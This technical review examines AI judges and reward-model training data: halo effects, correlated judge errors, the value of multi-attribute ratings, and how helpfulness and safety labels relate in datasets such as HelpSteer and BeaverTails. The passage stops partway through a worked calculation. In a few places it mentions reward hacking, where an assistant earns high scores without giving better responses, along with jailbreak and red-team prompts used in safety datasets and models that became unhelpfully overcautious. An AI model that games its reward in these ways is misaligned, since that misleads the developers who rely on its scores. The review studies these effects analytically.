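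The method works only if each edit damages just the attribute it targets. Human annotators checked the edits and their expected effects, but some published examples look imperfect. One edit shortens the summary to make it less informative and produces the phrase "doesn't decide the brand", which is awkward English, so a judge would be right to lower its fluency score too. The models are also old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current judges.

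Hu and colleagues also compared correlations on SummEval, a set of summaries that human experts had rated. GPT-3.5's scores on four attributes mostly correlated with each other more strongly than the experts' scores did. This is weaker evidence than the damaged texts provide, because the researchers sampled several scores from GPT-3.5 for each text, and averaging them strengthens correlations even without halo.

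### An essay-scoring audit that reversed its own result

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Sunkavalli tried to measure halo in AI judges and compare it with halo in trained people. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies used in Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

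Each judge's average correlation between competencies fell between 0.48 and 0.79. Sunkavalli does not count these raw correlations as evidence of halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. The study instead used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall level, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. If the residuals (the differences between a judge's actual and predicted scores) correlate across competencies, the judge is pushing an essay's scores up or down together. The average correlation between residuals was 0.264, with individual judges between 0.15 and 0.49.

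The registered comparison used trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays. Their residual correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and about 0.26 on the other, with an overall average of 0.148. The AI judges exceeded this average by 0.116, just above the registered margin of 0.10, which formally confirmed the hypothesis that AI judges show more halo.

But the two groups had rated different essays, in different languages, on different attributes. Sunkavalli therefore had the AI judges score the English essays on the same traits as the people, and put everyone into a single statistical model for each set. The result reversed:

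| Residual correlation | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First English set | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. The human figures changed greatly between the two analyses even though the ratings were the same, probably because the model estimates an essay's overall level from all its scores. When only the two people are in the model, an impression they share counts as the essay's real level. When 11 AI judges are added, their scores largely determine that level, and the people's shared impression counts as residual error. This would put the people at a disadvantage in the second comparison, just as the first had favored them. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, which seems right.

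### Scoring attributes separately

Sunkavalli also tested a remedy, in which six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call instead of giving all five scores in one reply. On the same essays, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. This suggests that writing the scores together causes about half of the measured halo, though some of the drop could instead come from separate calls having separate random errors.

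This is compatible with Feuer and colleagues' finding that separate scoring left the ranking of models largely the same. Halo that varies from one response to the next mostly cancels out in a model's average score.

In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) rate responses either one criterion at a time or on the whole rubric at once. On HelpSteer2, which was part of their data, the two methods led to the same verdict in 67% of cases for Luna, 84% for Gemini and 71% for DeepSeek.

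Some of these differences are random, since AI judges don't always give the same verdict twice. Across all nine test sets, the two methods agreed less often than two runs of the whole-rubric method did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. But the runs with separate criteria took place eight days earlier, and the models or their servers may have changed in between. Two DeepSeek runs with separate criteria, also eight days apart, agreed on 80.4% of verdicts, while DeepSeek runs with different methods agreed on 77% to 78%. Timing therefore probably explains most of DeepSeek's apparent method effect, and the method itself perhaps 3 points.

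Gemini was 4.5 points less accurate on HelpSteer2 when it saw the whole rubric, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study's main conclusions were the same under both methods. Changed verdicts are also only indirect evidence about halo, because the number of scores a judge changes doesn't show whether its ratings of different attributes became more distinct.

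### Why more AI judges don't remove the errors they share

Averaging several raters is the usual cure for rating error, and it works when their errors are independent. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, a study of AI judging panels, give a formula for what happens when they aren't. If every pair of judges has errors that correlate at γ, then N judges are worth only

effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

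At γ = 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges, and 13 are equivalent to 1.9. The effective number never exceeds 1/γ, which is 2 here, however large the panel.

Acharya and colleagues had 13 open-weight models rate 1,000 responses from each of HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. The judges' scores correlated at an average of 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. Using these values in the formula, they concluded that a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.0 judges on HelpSteer2 and 1.4 on UltraFeedback. But the formula requires the correlation between the judges' errors, and they used the correlation between scores, which also reflects real differences between responses. Two perfect judges' scores would correlate at 1, and the calculation would wrongly treat that agreement as shared error. The correlation may be higher on UltraFeedback simply because its responses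 come from a wide mix of strong and weak models.

The paper also reports a measurement closer to what the formula needs. Acharya and colleagues recorded whether each judge's ratings for a response fell within a set distance of the reference ratings. These hits and misses correlated between judges at 0.47 to 0.53 on HelpSteer2 and 0.45 to 0.53 on UltraFeedback, depending on the distance, so judges tend to miss on the same responses. Mistakes in the reference ratings would also produce this pattern, because accurate judges would all miss on the responses with mistaken reference ratings.

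Rating error in the human labels doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, however. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on HelpSteer2, four AI judges had an average kappa of 0.66 with each other but only 0.31 with the human labels. If the judges' scores had nothing in common except the qualities that the labels measure, their agreement with the labels should be roughly √(0.66 × label reliability). With the *Poolwise* reliabilities, that is between 0.58 and 0.74, depending on the attribute. The observed 0.31 is far lower, though this calculation treats kappas as correlations. The judges also gave lower scores than the annotators on average, which reduces kappa, and they worked from a shorter rubric. The resulting disagreements are still errors that the judges share, at least by the annotators' standard.

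One of the four judges, Jev, is a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. Despite this difference in design, the other judges repeated Jev's answer in 35 of their 36 verdicts on its most confident HelpSteer2 errors. The median of the other three judges' verdicts was 8.0 points less accurate than the best single judge on HelpSteer2, and it was not significantly better than the best judge on any of the nine test sets.

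Shared error can also make two attributes look more closely related as a panel grows. In an invented example, correctness and style are unrelated in the responses, and each has a variance of 1. Every judge adds the same general impression of a response to both scores, with a variance of 0.5, and separate random error to each score, with a variance of 1.5. One judge's scores for the two attributes correlate at 0.5 / 3, or 0.17. Averaging ten judges cuts the random variance to 0.15 but leaves the variance of the shared impression at 0.5, so the correlation rises to 0.30. The panel's reliability is high, at 0.91, even though the correlation comes entirely from halo.

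Acharya and colleagues propose replacing the average of the judges' score vectors with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This protects a panel from a single judge that fails badly, for example by producing unreadable output that software records as all zeros. The method works only if more than half of the judges are sound, so it does not protect against an impression that they all share.

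## Do the extra attributes tell a reward model anything that overall quality does not?

The extra attributes add little or nothing to a good helpfulness rating as predictors of which response people prefer overall. They are more useful when the standard for judging responses changes, for example when a user cares more about humor than accuracy. Some evidence also suggests that they make a reward model harder to exploit.

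The basic test is to train one reward model on all the attributes and another on a single overall rating, then compare how often each picks the better of two responses. If the attributes are redundant, the two models should do about equally well, but equal scores don't prove redundancy. Complexity ratings, for example, could contain a lot of information that the overall rating lacks and still not help predict an overall preference that barely depends on complexity.

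### One rating against five

Wang and colleagues tested this for HelpSteer2-Preference by training two versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the HelpSteer2 ratings, one to predict all five attributes and the other to predict only helpfulness. They tested both on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses in four categories. Each Chat pair has a good answer and a bad one, and each Chat-Hard pair has a great answer and a good one. Safety pairs compare refusing an unsafe request with complying, and Reasoning pairs compare right and wrong answers in math and code.

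| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Five attributes | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Overall | 92.4 | 93.0 |

By a rough calculation, each overall score has a standard error of about half a point, so the 0.6-point gap could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the four extra attributes brought no measurable benefit.

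The five-attribute model scored slightly below the model trained only on helpfulness, even though the team chose its attribute weights to do well on RewardBench itself. As with the earlier HelpSteer2 reward model, they tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. These included a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for everything else, so the best combination could have been the helpfulness prediction alone. Wang and colleagues also point out that a single output is simpler, because the objectives can't conflict and nobody has to choose weights.

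A second measurement of overall quality seems to have helped more than the other attributes did. Training the helpfulness-only model further on annotators' preferences between the two responses raised its score to 93.7. But training on the preferences first gave only 92.2, so differences of this size depend on training details as well as on the data.

The preferences already reflect much of what the other attributes measure. Annotators had instructions to rank responses by instruction-following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and to penalize unnecessary verbosity. They also explained their choices in writing, and an AI model classified 61.4% of these explanations as discussing correctness or completeness, 30.3% coherence or clarity, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. A model that learns the overall preference therefore also learns something about these qualities,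 roughly in proportion to how much they mattered to annotators.

RewardBench is also poorly suited to detecting small differences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, consider it no longer relevant for top reward models, some of which score above 95%. Right and wrong answers to RewardBench's math questions are formatted differently, so models can use the format to tell them apart. GPT-4 supplied some of the labels for Chat-Hard, the only category where the five-attribute model scored higher.

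### The UltraFeedback comparison

UltraFeedback seems to point the other way, because the average of its four attributes was a slightly better training label than GPT-4's overall score. The results that Cui and colleagues report for each test set show where the difference arose:

| Test set, accuracy (%) | Average of four attributes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0 | 71.0 |
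| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Stanford SHP | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2 | 62.0 |
| Average | 71.0 | 69.9 |

Both models were also trained on outside data from the first three sources, which may have hidden most of the difference between the two kinds of label. The 3.2-point gap on WebGPT is probably the most informative, because WebGPT was not in the training data.

However, both reward models output a single number, so this comparison shows which label was better, not whether a model benefits from predicting several attributes. The average could also have done better because GPT-4 saw all four responses when it rated the attributes, or because averaging reduces random error. If four scores for the same quality each have a reliability of 0.7 and independent errors, their average has a reliability of 0.90. A fairer test would ask GPT-4 for the overall score four times,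 with all four responses in view, and average the results. If the attribute average still did better, that would be stronger evidence that the attributes add information.

### Keeping length apart from quality

In the original HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues give a different reason to keep the attributes. Longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a model trained only on which response won may learn to reward length itself. They argue that a model also trained to predict verbosity can separate length from quality. When they used their reward model to train assistants, they included only helpfulness, correctness and coherence in the composite, leaving out complexity and verbosity.

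Length bias can greatly reduce a reward model's accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a single-output model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference's English data chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was verbose. For a model trained on the multilingual part of the same dataset, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Neither model predicted verbosity, so changing the training data can remove much of the bias without an extra attribute.

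The argument is also weaker for HelpSteer2 than for most datasets. Its verbosity and helpfulness ratings correlate at only 0.06, so training a reward model on helpfulness alone is unlikely to teach it to reward length.

### Training on preferences and attributes together

The standard reward model for preference data is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response one score r, and the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

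P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce both a Bradley–Terry score and a prediction for each attribute. Training adjusts the Bradley–Terry scores to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Both outputs use the same embedding, the list of numbers with which the network represents a prompt and response, so the attribute ratings can improve the preference score even if a developer later ignores the attribute predictions.

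On RewardBench, the preference score of a small model, Gemma 2B, improved clearly:

| Training data | Preferences only | Preferences and attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 preference pairs, plus HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| 400,000 preference pairs, plus UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 |

The attribute predictions also improved. For Mistral 7B with the smaller preference set and HelpSteer2, their average on RewardBench rose from 66.0 to 79.9 when the model also trained on preferences.

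The joint model was also trained on more data, so these gains don't show that the attributes hold separate information. With HelpSteer2, over half of Gemma's 6.8-point gain came from the Safety category, where accuracy rose from 66.2 to 81.1, although none of the five attributes measures safety. This looks more like a general improvement in the embedding than a contribution from any particular attribute. A useful control would add only HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, but the main comparisons don't include one.

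Zhang and colleagues controlled the data better in an experiment on reward hacking, which is when an assistant learns to get high scores without giving better responses. They kept only the rated responses that also appeared in the preference data, so the attribute ratings added labels but no new text. They then used each reward model to train an assistant or to pick the best of many responses, and graded the results with a larger "gold" reward model. The model trained jointly on preferences and attribute ratings did best in both uses, even when they used only its preference score.

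One of the alternatives, ODIN, has separate outputs for quality and length. Its gold scores rose modestly when it was used to pick the best of many responses but fell when it was used to train an assistant, so separating out length was not enough in this test. The joint model's advantage is some of the best evidence for collecting attribute ratings, although that advantage could come mostly from the helpfulness ratings.

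The paper's theory also depends on overlap. Its first theorem gives a lower limit for a response's average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

ε is a constant allowance for error, and c depends on how strongly the attributes, taken together, are associated with the preference. The proof assumes that this association is not negative. If it is zero, c is also zero, and a high preference score no longer guarantees anything about the attributes. The theorem therefore covers only the information that the two kinds of label share, and doesn't show whether the attributes add any.

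### Many directions in one model

A reward model can also have several outputs without any attribute ratings. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the last step of a reward model, which calculates the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Each set of weights is a direction in the embedding space, and changing the direction gives a different reward model.

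To find useful directions, the Decomposed Reward Models method subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's in each of 550,000 pairs, then applies principal component analysis to the differences. Gemma 2B's embedding has 2,048 numbers, so there are 2,048 components. The method treats each component as a separate reward model, and the experiments use the 100 with the largest eigenvalues.

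With Gemma 2B, the first component did about as well on RewardBench as a trained single-output model (73.5% and 73.3%). Other components did much better than that model on narrower standards. On pairs that tested humor and entertainment, one component reached 96.4%, compared with 69.0% for the single-output model. The component scores on these narrower standards are inflated, because each is the highest score that any of 100 components got on the test examples themselves.

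The team also ran a fairer test, in which the method learned how to weight the components from five examples of each standard:

| Average over five standards, accuracy (%) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| 100 random directions, better of two versions | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| 100 principal components | 90.0 | 93.1 |

Random directions achieved about 70% of the gain for Gemma and about a third for Llama. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having many directions to choose from and a few examples of what the user wants, whether or not the directions are principal components.

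All this is compatible with ratings that have only a few dimensions. The components describe how responses differ, including differences that raters may not care about. If z is the difference between two embeddings, the analysis uses the average of the products zzᵀ. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged. Apart from a step that centers the data, the components would be the same if every preference were reversed. (Preferences still have an indirect influence, because Luo and colleagues mostly used embeddings from models already trained as reward models.)

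A rating can be pictured as one direction in the embedding space. If helpfulness and correctness point in nearly the same direction, their ratings contain about one dimension, even if the embedding has thousands. Ratings also can't show whether a model represents a quality that nobody rated, such as humor, which isn't one of HelpSteer2's five attributes.

The number of components isn't a count of separate human preferences. The weights for storytelling, humor and linguistic creativity correlated at about 0.87, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that some of these standards may be redundant. Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 components, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether the last components capture anything but noise.

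### When judges agree on the attributes

If a judge's attribute ratings fully determined its overall verdict, and all judges combined them in the same way, judges who agreed on every attribute would always choose the same winner. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 AI judges, 50,013 pairs of responses and 87 attributes. Each judge compared the two responses on one attribute at a time, in both orders, for a total of 182.7 million calls.

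When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These averages exclude two judges with severe position bias. They also exclude comparisons where either judge's answer changed with the order of the responses, which removes many of the difficult cases. Agreement was lower on some of the attributes that matter most. Judges who chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of comparisons and on the correctness of the final answer in 66.0%.

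Cao and colleagues then looked at cases where at least 20 attributes could be compared and two judges agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 26% across the full collection, so agreeing on the attributes removes only some of the disagreement.

The paper's main explanation is that judges give the attributes different weights. For each judge, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts its verdicts from its attribute comparisons. The weights were stable when they refitted the formula on different parts of the data (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), but weights from different judges correlated at only 0.61. The low correlation probably overstates how differently the judges behave, because moving weight between two overlapping attributes changes few verdicts.

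The 14.5% could also have other explanations. The comparisons record which response has more of an attribute, but not how much more. Two judges might agree that one answer is clearer and the other more detailed, yet disagree about which difference is larger. A comparison could also be missing up to 67 of the 87 attributes.

Attribute ratings are useful for adapting a judge to a new standard. Cao and colleagues fitted new attribute weights to each dataset's labels, which raised the judges' average accuracy from 66.48% to 71.97%. For four judges, they also tried using only the six attributes with the largest weights, and fine-tuning the judge on the labels without attributes.

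| Judge, accuracy (%) | Unchanged | 6 attributes | 87 attributes | Fine-tuned on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 68.58 | 69.49 | 72.94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 70.94 | 71.58 | 73.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 73.26 | 74.29 | 75.65 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 70.69 | 72.04 | 68.48 |

Six attributes achieved 70% to 87% of the gain from using all 87 attributes. Fine-tuning with all the labels did better than any set of attributes for three of the four judges, but with only 256 labels per dataset, reweighting the attributes did better than fine-tuning for all four. Attributes therefore seem most useful when labels for the new standard are scarce.

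The six attributes could differ for each dataset, so the result doesn't mean that six dimensions are enough everywhere. Preferred responses tended to be more verbose in Nectar but less verbose in PPE Best-of-K, so no fixed set of weights would suit both datasets. Even within a dataset, the right weights may depend on the question, which is why some reward models, such as ArmoRM, adjust them to the prompt.

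### What HelpSteer3 collects

NVIDIA stopped publishing numerical attribute ratings when it released HelpSteer3. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for 2 to 10 sentences of feedback on each response. Annotators had to begin by stating how helpful the response was, on five levels from "not" to "perfectly", so the text still contains a helpfulness rating. Other annotators then used the feedback to edit the responses.

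The reason Wang and colleagues give for the change is that fixed dimensions may leave out too much, not that the attributes were redundant. For example, a low correctness score doesn't show where the mistake is in a response of several thousand words.

HelpSteer3-Preference covers the same prompts and has 40,476 pairs, each with an overall preference and short written reasons. Its introduction justifies the new data by its harder tasks and additional languages, not by any problem with attribute ratings. Annotators also marked specific faults, such as incorrect information, missing information and repetition, but the published dataset omits these labels.

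Later in 2025, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) brought back named attributes in a more flexible form. It used an AI model to turn HelpSteer3's written feedback into yes-or-no principles, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable. It dropped helpfulness because that is an overall judgment, and kept a principle only if all of a response's annotators had raised a similar point.

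Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this yes-or-no format. First, people like responses for different reasons. For example, the top comment in some Reddit forums is the funniest, while the top answer on a mathematics site is usually the most correct. Second, annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and a yes-or-no question avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained this way can outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data, and users can choose which principle to apply.

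The final data contain 1,414 different principles, with clarity, accuracy and relevance among the most common words. Annotators often use different words for the same quality, such as "accuracy" and "correctness", so there are fewer distinct dimensions than principles.

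## Is safety a separate dimension in these data?

HelpSteer and UltraFeedback can't be used to answer this question because neither includes harmlessness ratings. In datasets that label helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the two labels are nearly unrelated, though the response labeled more helpful is slightly more likely to be the one labeled less harmless. That result comes from prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and would probably differ for other prompts.

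A factor analysis can only group the attributes it is given. The table has no harmlessness score, so no safety factor can appear, however much the responses differ in safety. The lack of a safety factor is therefore not evidence either way on whether safety is separate from overall quality.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) lists toxicity, stereotypes and privacy among the risks that UltraFeedback doesn't adequately address. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a separate dataset, UltraSafety, to help fill this gap. It was built from 3,000 harmful instructions and 830 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4 marked each response as harmless or harmful.

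Training results also suggest that UltraFeedback's ratings contain little information about safety. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that training the open model Tulu 2 on UltraFeedback raised its average benchmark score from 56.8 to 61.0, but its safety score only from 91.8 to 91.9. The safety score had little room to rise but could fall, since training only on the prompts from ShareGPT lowered it to 87.5 while raising the average to 57.9.

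### Rescoring UltraFeedback for safety

*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, takes a more direct approach. It used reward models to rescore 500 random pairs from the chosen-or-rejected version of UltraFeedback and counted how often each scorer preferred the chosen response. The last column below gives correlations calculated from these agreement rates. For two either-or choices, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 50% agreement gives zero.

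| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, overall score | 73.0% | 0.46 |
| ArmoRM-8B, overall score | 74.6% | 0.49 |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety output | 45.2% | −0.10 |

The first two figures are about as high as one could expect. The independent reward model in *When Data is the Algorithm* agreed with UltraFeedback's order about 75% of the time, and humans agree with UltraFeedback only 59–68% of the time.

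The safety output's 45.2% is slightly below chance (p = 0.033). With 500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to just under 50%, so the correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to almost zero. This suggests only that choosing the response UltraFeedback prefers does not tend to select the one this safety output prefers.

The paper describes the result as consistent with labels that encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Whether they do depends on what the safety output measures. ArmoRM combines 19 outputs (*reward-lens*, 2026). To produce them, the developers froze an existing reward model and fitted a single linear layer on top (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). Both ArmoRM scores in the table therefore use the same embedding. The overall score does well with that embedding, so the safety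 output's low agreement can't be explained by the underlying model failing to process UltraFeedback's responses.

But the safety output was trained on BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to provocative prompts. In such data, refusals and warnings tend to be safe, and detailed instructions tend to be unsafe. The output may therefore give low scores to detailed instructions even when the user needs them, as with a question about a spreadsheet. UltraFeedback ratings tend to favor detailed answers, so this effect alone could push agreement below 50% even if none of the chosen responses were dangerous. Human safety ratings of the same 500 pairs would show whether low safety scores reflect danger or only detail.

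### How annotators kept the two labels apart

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, to red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful replies. The larger release covers 16,851 prompts, and annotators labeled 55% of the question-and-answer pairs unsafe.

Annotation had two stages. Annotators first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category, so a harmless reply to a dangerous question was safe. Annotators then ranked the responses to each prompt twice:

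- **Helpfulness**: they were to ignore safety, law, morality and even correctness, because what mattered was "to get the job done". If a user asked for a crime plan, a more detailed plan was more helpful.
- **Harmlessness**: every safe response had to rank above every unsafe one. Among safe responses, one that offered advice, facts or legal guidance ranked above a bare refusal.

An earlier version of the process combined the stages, and annotators and researchers disagreed so often about what counted as harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable.

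In *Safe RLHF*, a related project from the same university, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that annotators could struggle to understand "artificially decoupled" preferences, and wrote guides to explain them. Annotators still agreed with each other more often on the separate labels (69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.65%). One likely reason is that people differ in how much helpfulness they would give up for safety when choosing an overall preference, a trade-off that exists only if the two labels mean different things.

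Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, used 19 categories of harm and had GPT-4 suggest labels to the annotators. In their guidelines, they describe safety as independent of correctness, informativeness and instruction-following, but warn that it often conflicts with them when the request is unsafe. If a user asks how to make a bomb, a more accurate and complete answer is also more dangerous.

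The definition of helpfulness also changed to make accuracy, which BeaverTails annotators were told to ignore, the top priority. A refusal that explained the dangers of sulfuric acid and gave first-aid advice counted as more helpful than "Sorry, I can't help you."

The labels agree in one published example and conflict in another. In the first, a user wants to bribe an official. One response explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The annotators preferred the warning on both labels. In the second example, both responses describe ways to break into a government database, and the annotators marked the longer one as more helpful and more harmful. Under the BeaverTails rule, the bribery instructions would presumably have been rated more helpful than the warning, so the correlation between the labels depends partly on the annotation guidelines.

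### How often the labels conflict

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that the two labels favor different responses in 53.83% of pairs. They used a subset of BeaverTails with about 10,000 pairs, also distributed as PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. In HelpSteer, only 11.86% of pairs have any conflict among three attributes, and 17.94% among all five.

The BeaverTails conflict rate is close to the 50% expected from unrelated labels, and the correlation calculated from it is only −0.08, although Li and colleagues take the rate as a sign of a "strong conflicting nature". HelpSteer's attributes are the unusual ones, because three unrelated labels would show at least one conflict in 75% of pairs, and five would in 94%.

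Rating error probably makes the opposition look weaker than it is. The standard correction, applied above to HelpSteer2, also works here, with each label's reliability set to twice its agreement rate, minus 1. It again assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent.

BeaverTails annotators agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Correcting for those rates gives a correlation of −0.33, or conflict in 66% of pairs. The higher agreement rates from Dai and colleagues give −0.22, or conflict in 61%. Neither set of rates was measured on exactly this subset. The annotators also gave both rankings with the safety labels in view, so their mistakes on the two may not have been independent.

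The relationship between helpfulness and safety is similarly weak for single responses. Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on the BeaverTails helpfulness rankings and found that its scores were not significantly correlated with whether a response was labeled safe.

All of this evidence comes from red-team prompts. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) also describes the 10,000-pair subset as red-team data, so the 53.83% figure is effectively for harmful prompts, although some are milder than others. A literature search found no correlation coefficient between the two preference labels in either dataset, no conflict rate for the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and no comparison of harmful with ordinary prompts.

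### Why the answer depends on the prompts

Nearly every response to an ordinary request is safe. If 100 people ask for a pasta recipe and every answer is harmless, the safety ratings don't vary, so they can't correlate with any other rating. This is an extreme case of range restriction, which may also have affected the safety verdicts on Arena-Hard-Auto.

On harmful requests, the relationship depends on which responses are being compared. The BeaverTails ranking rules lead to different expectations for three kinds of pairs:

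| Pair of responses | Probably more helpful | More harmless | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal and an unsafe answer | Unsafe answer | Refusal | Conflict |
| Two unsafe answers | More detailed answer | Probably the vaguer answer | Conflict |
| Two safe answers | More informative answer | Often the more informative answer | Agree |

A conflict rate near 50% could therefore be an average over one group of pairs that mostly conflict and another that mostly agree. The released data include a safety label for each response, so anyone could calculate the rate separately for each kind of pair.

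The correlation between safety and helpfulness also depends on which model writes the responses. Three rounds of safety training by Dai and colleagues reduced the share of harmful responses on their test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, which lowers the standard deviation of a safe-or-unsafe label from 0.50 to 0.15. Suppose unsafe responses are, on average, one standard deviation more helpful than safe ones, both before and after training. The correlation would then weaken from −0.50 to −0.15 only because there are fewer unsafe responses.

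Better responses can also remove a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that focused too much on harmlessness and became much less useful. To collect the harmlessness data, annotators had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the models never saw what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looked like. Li and colleagues had models write new responses for 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs, and obtained 2,102 that scored higher than both originals on both qualities. The scores came from the models being trained, so that success rate may be too high, but many of the conflicts seem to come from the available responses rather than the requests.

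A trade-off in training also does not imply a negative correlation in ratings. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) plots how the helpfulness and harmlessness of Qwen3 and Gemma3 models change as training puts more weight on one or the other. The two qualities could trade off in such curves and still rise together across a typical set of responses, because most of those responses could improve on both.

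### An invented example of pooling

Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 4 to score four responses to a medication question and four to a request for help with a burglary. Careful answers to the medication question tend to be both safer and more useful, while safer answers to the burglary request tend to be less useful to the burglar.

| Safety score | Helpfulness, medication | Helpfulness, burglary |
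|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

The correlation between safety and helpfulness is 0.6 for the medication responses, −0.8 for the burglary responses and −0.1 for all eight responses together. The participation ratio is 1.47 for medication, 1.22 for burglary and 1.98 for the pooled scores. Safety and helpfulness are clearly related within each group, but they look like almost perfectly separate dimensions when the scores are pooled.

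Subtracting each prompt's average would leave the correlation at −0.1, because both prompts already have the same average scores. The analyst would need to calculate the correlation separately for each type of request.

### Safety may not be a single dimension

Safety may have several dimensions of its own, given how the harm categories correlate. In BeaverTails, hate speech and discrimination correlate at 0.408. In PKU-SafeRLHF, economic crime and white-collar crime correlate at 0.55, but most other pairs of categories have low or negative correlations. PKU-SafeRLHF interprets this pattern as a sign that the categories distinguish well between types of harm.

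However, these correlations mostly reflect the prompts' topics. An answer about tax fraud rarely involves animal abuse, so the two labels seldom occur together, even if a model that gives bad answers on one topic also gives bad answers on the other. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines also let annotators leave out a category if its harm was much less serious than others in the same response, which lowers the correlations further. A better test would compare models by how often they respond unsafely to prompts in each category. If the same models did badly in every category, a single safety dimension might be enough to describe how they differ.

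## What does the overlap do to a combined helpfulness and safety score?

Adding one safety rating to several overlapping quality ratings gives a score that mostly measures quality. In the example below, safety has a fifth of the assigned weight but contributes only 6.8% of the composite's variance. Developers can raise that share in several ways, each with a drawback, though some may want quality to dominate.

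The calculation uses effective weights, which Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace to work by Stanley and Wang in 1968. If a composite C adds up attributes x with weights w, then

effective weight of attribute i = wᵢ × covariance(xᵢ, C) / variance(C)

The covariance of two scores is their correlation times both standard deviations. The effective weights of all the attributes add up to 1. An attribute's effective weight is high if its scores vary widely, or if it correlates with other attributes in the composite, which partly duplicate its scores.

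### A worked example

Suppose a developer averages five standardized attributes, so each has a weight of 20%. Four measure quality and correlate with each other at 0.8. The fifth is safety, which is uncorrelated with the rest. Since equal weights cancel out of the formula, each can be treated as 1. An attribute's covariance with the composite is then the sum of its correlations with all five attributes, including a correlation of 1 with itself:

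- **Each quality attribute**: 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4
- **Safety**: 1
- **Variance of the composite**: 4 × 3.4 + 1 = 14.6
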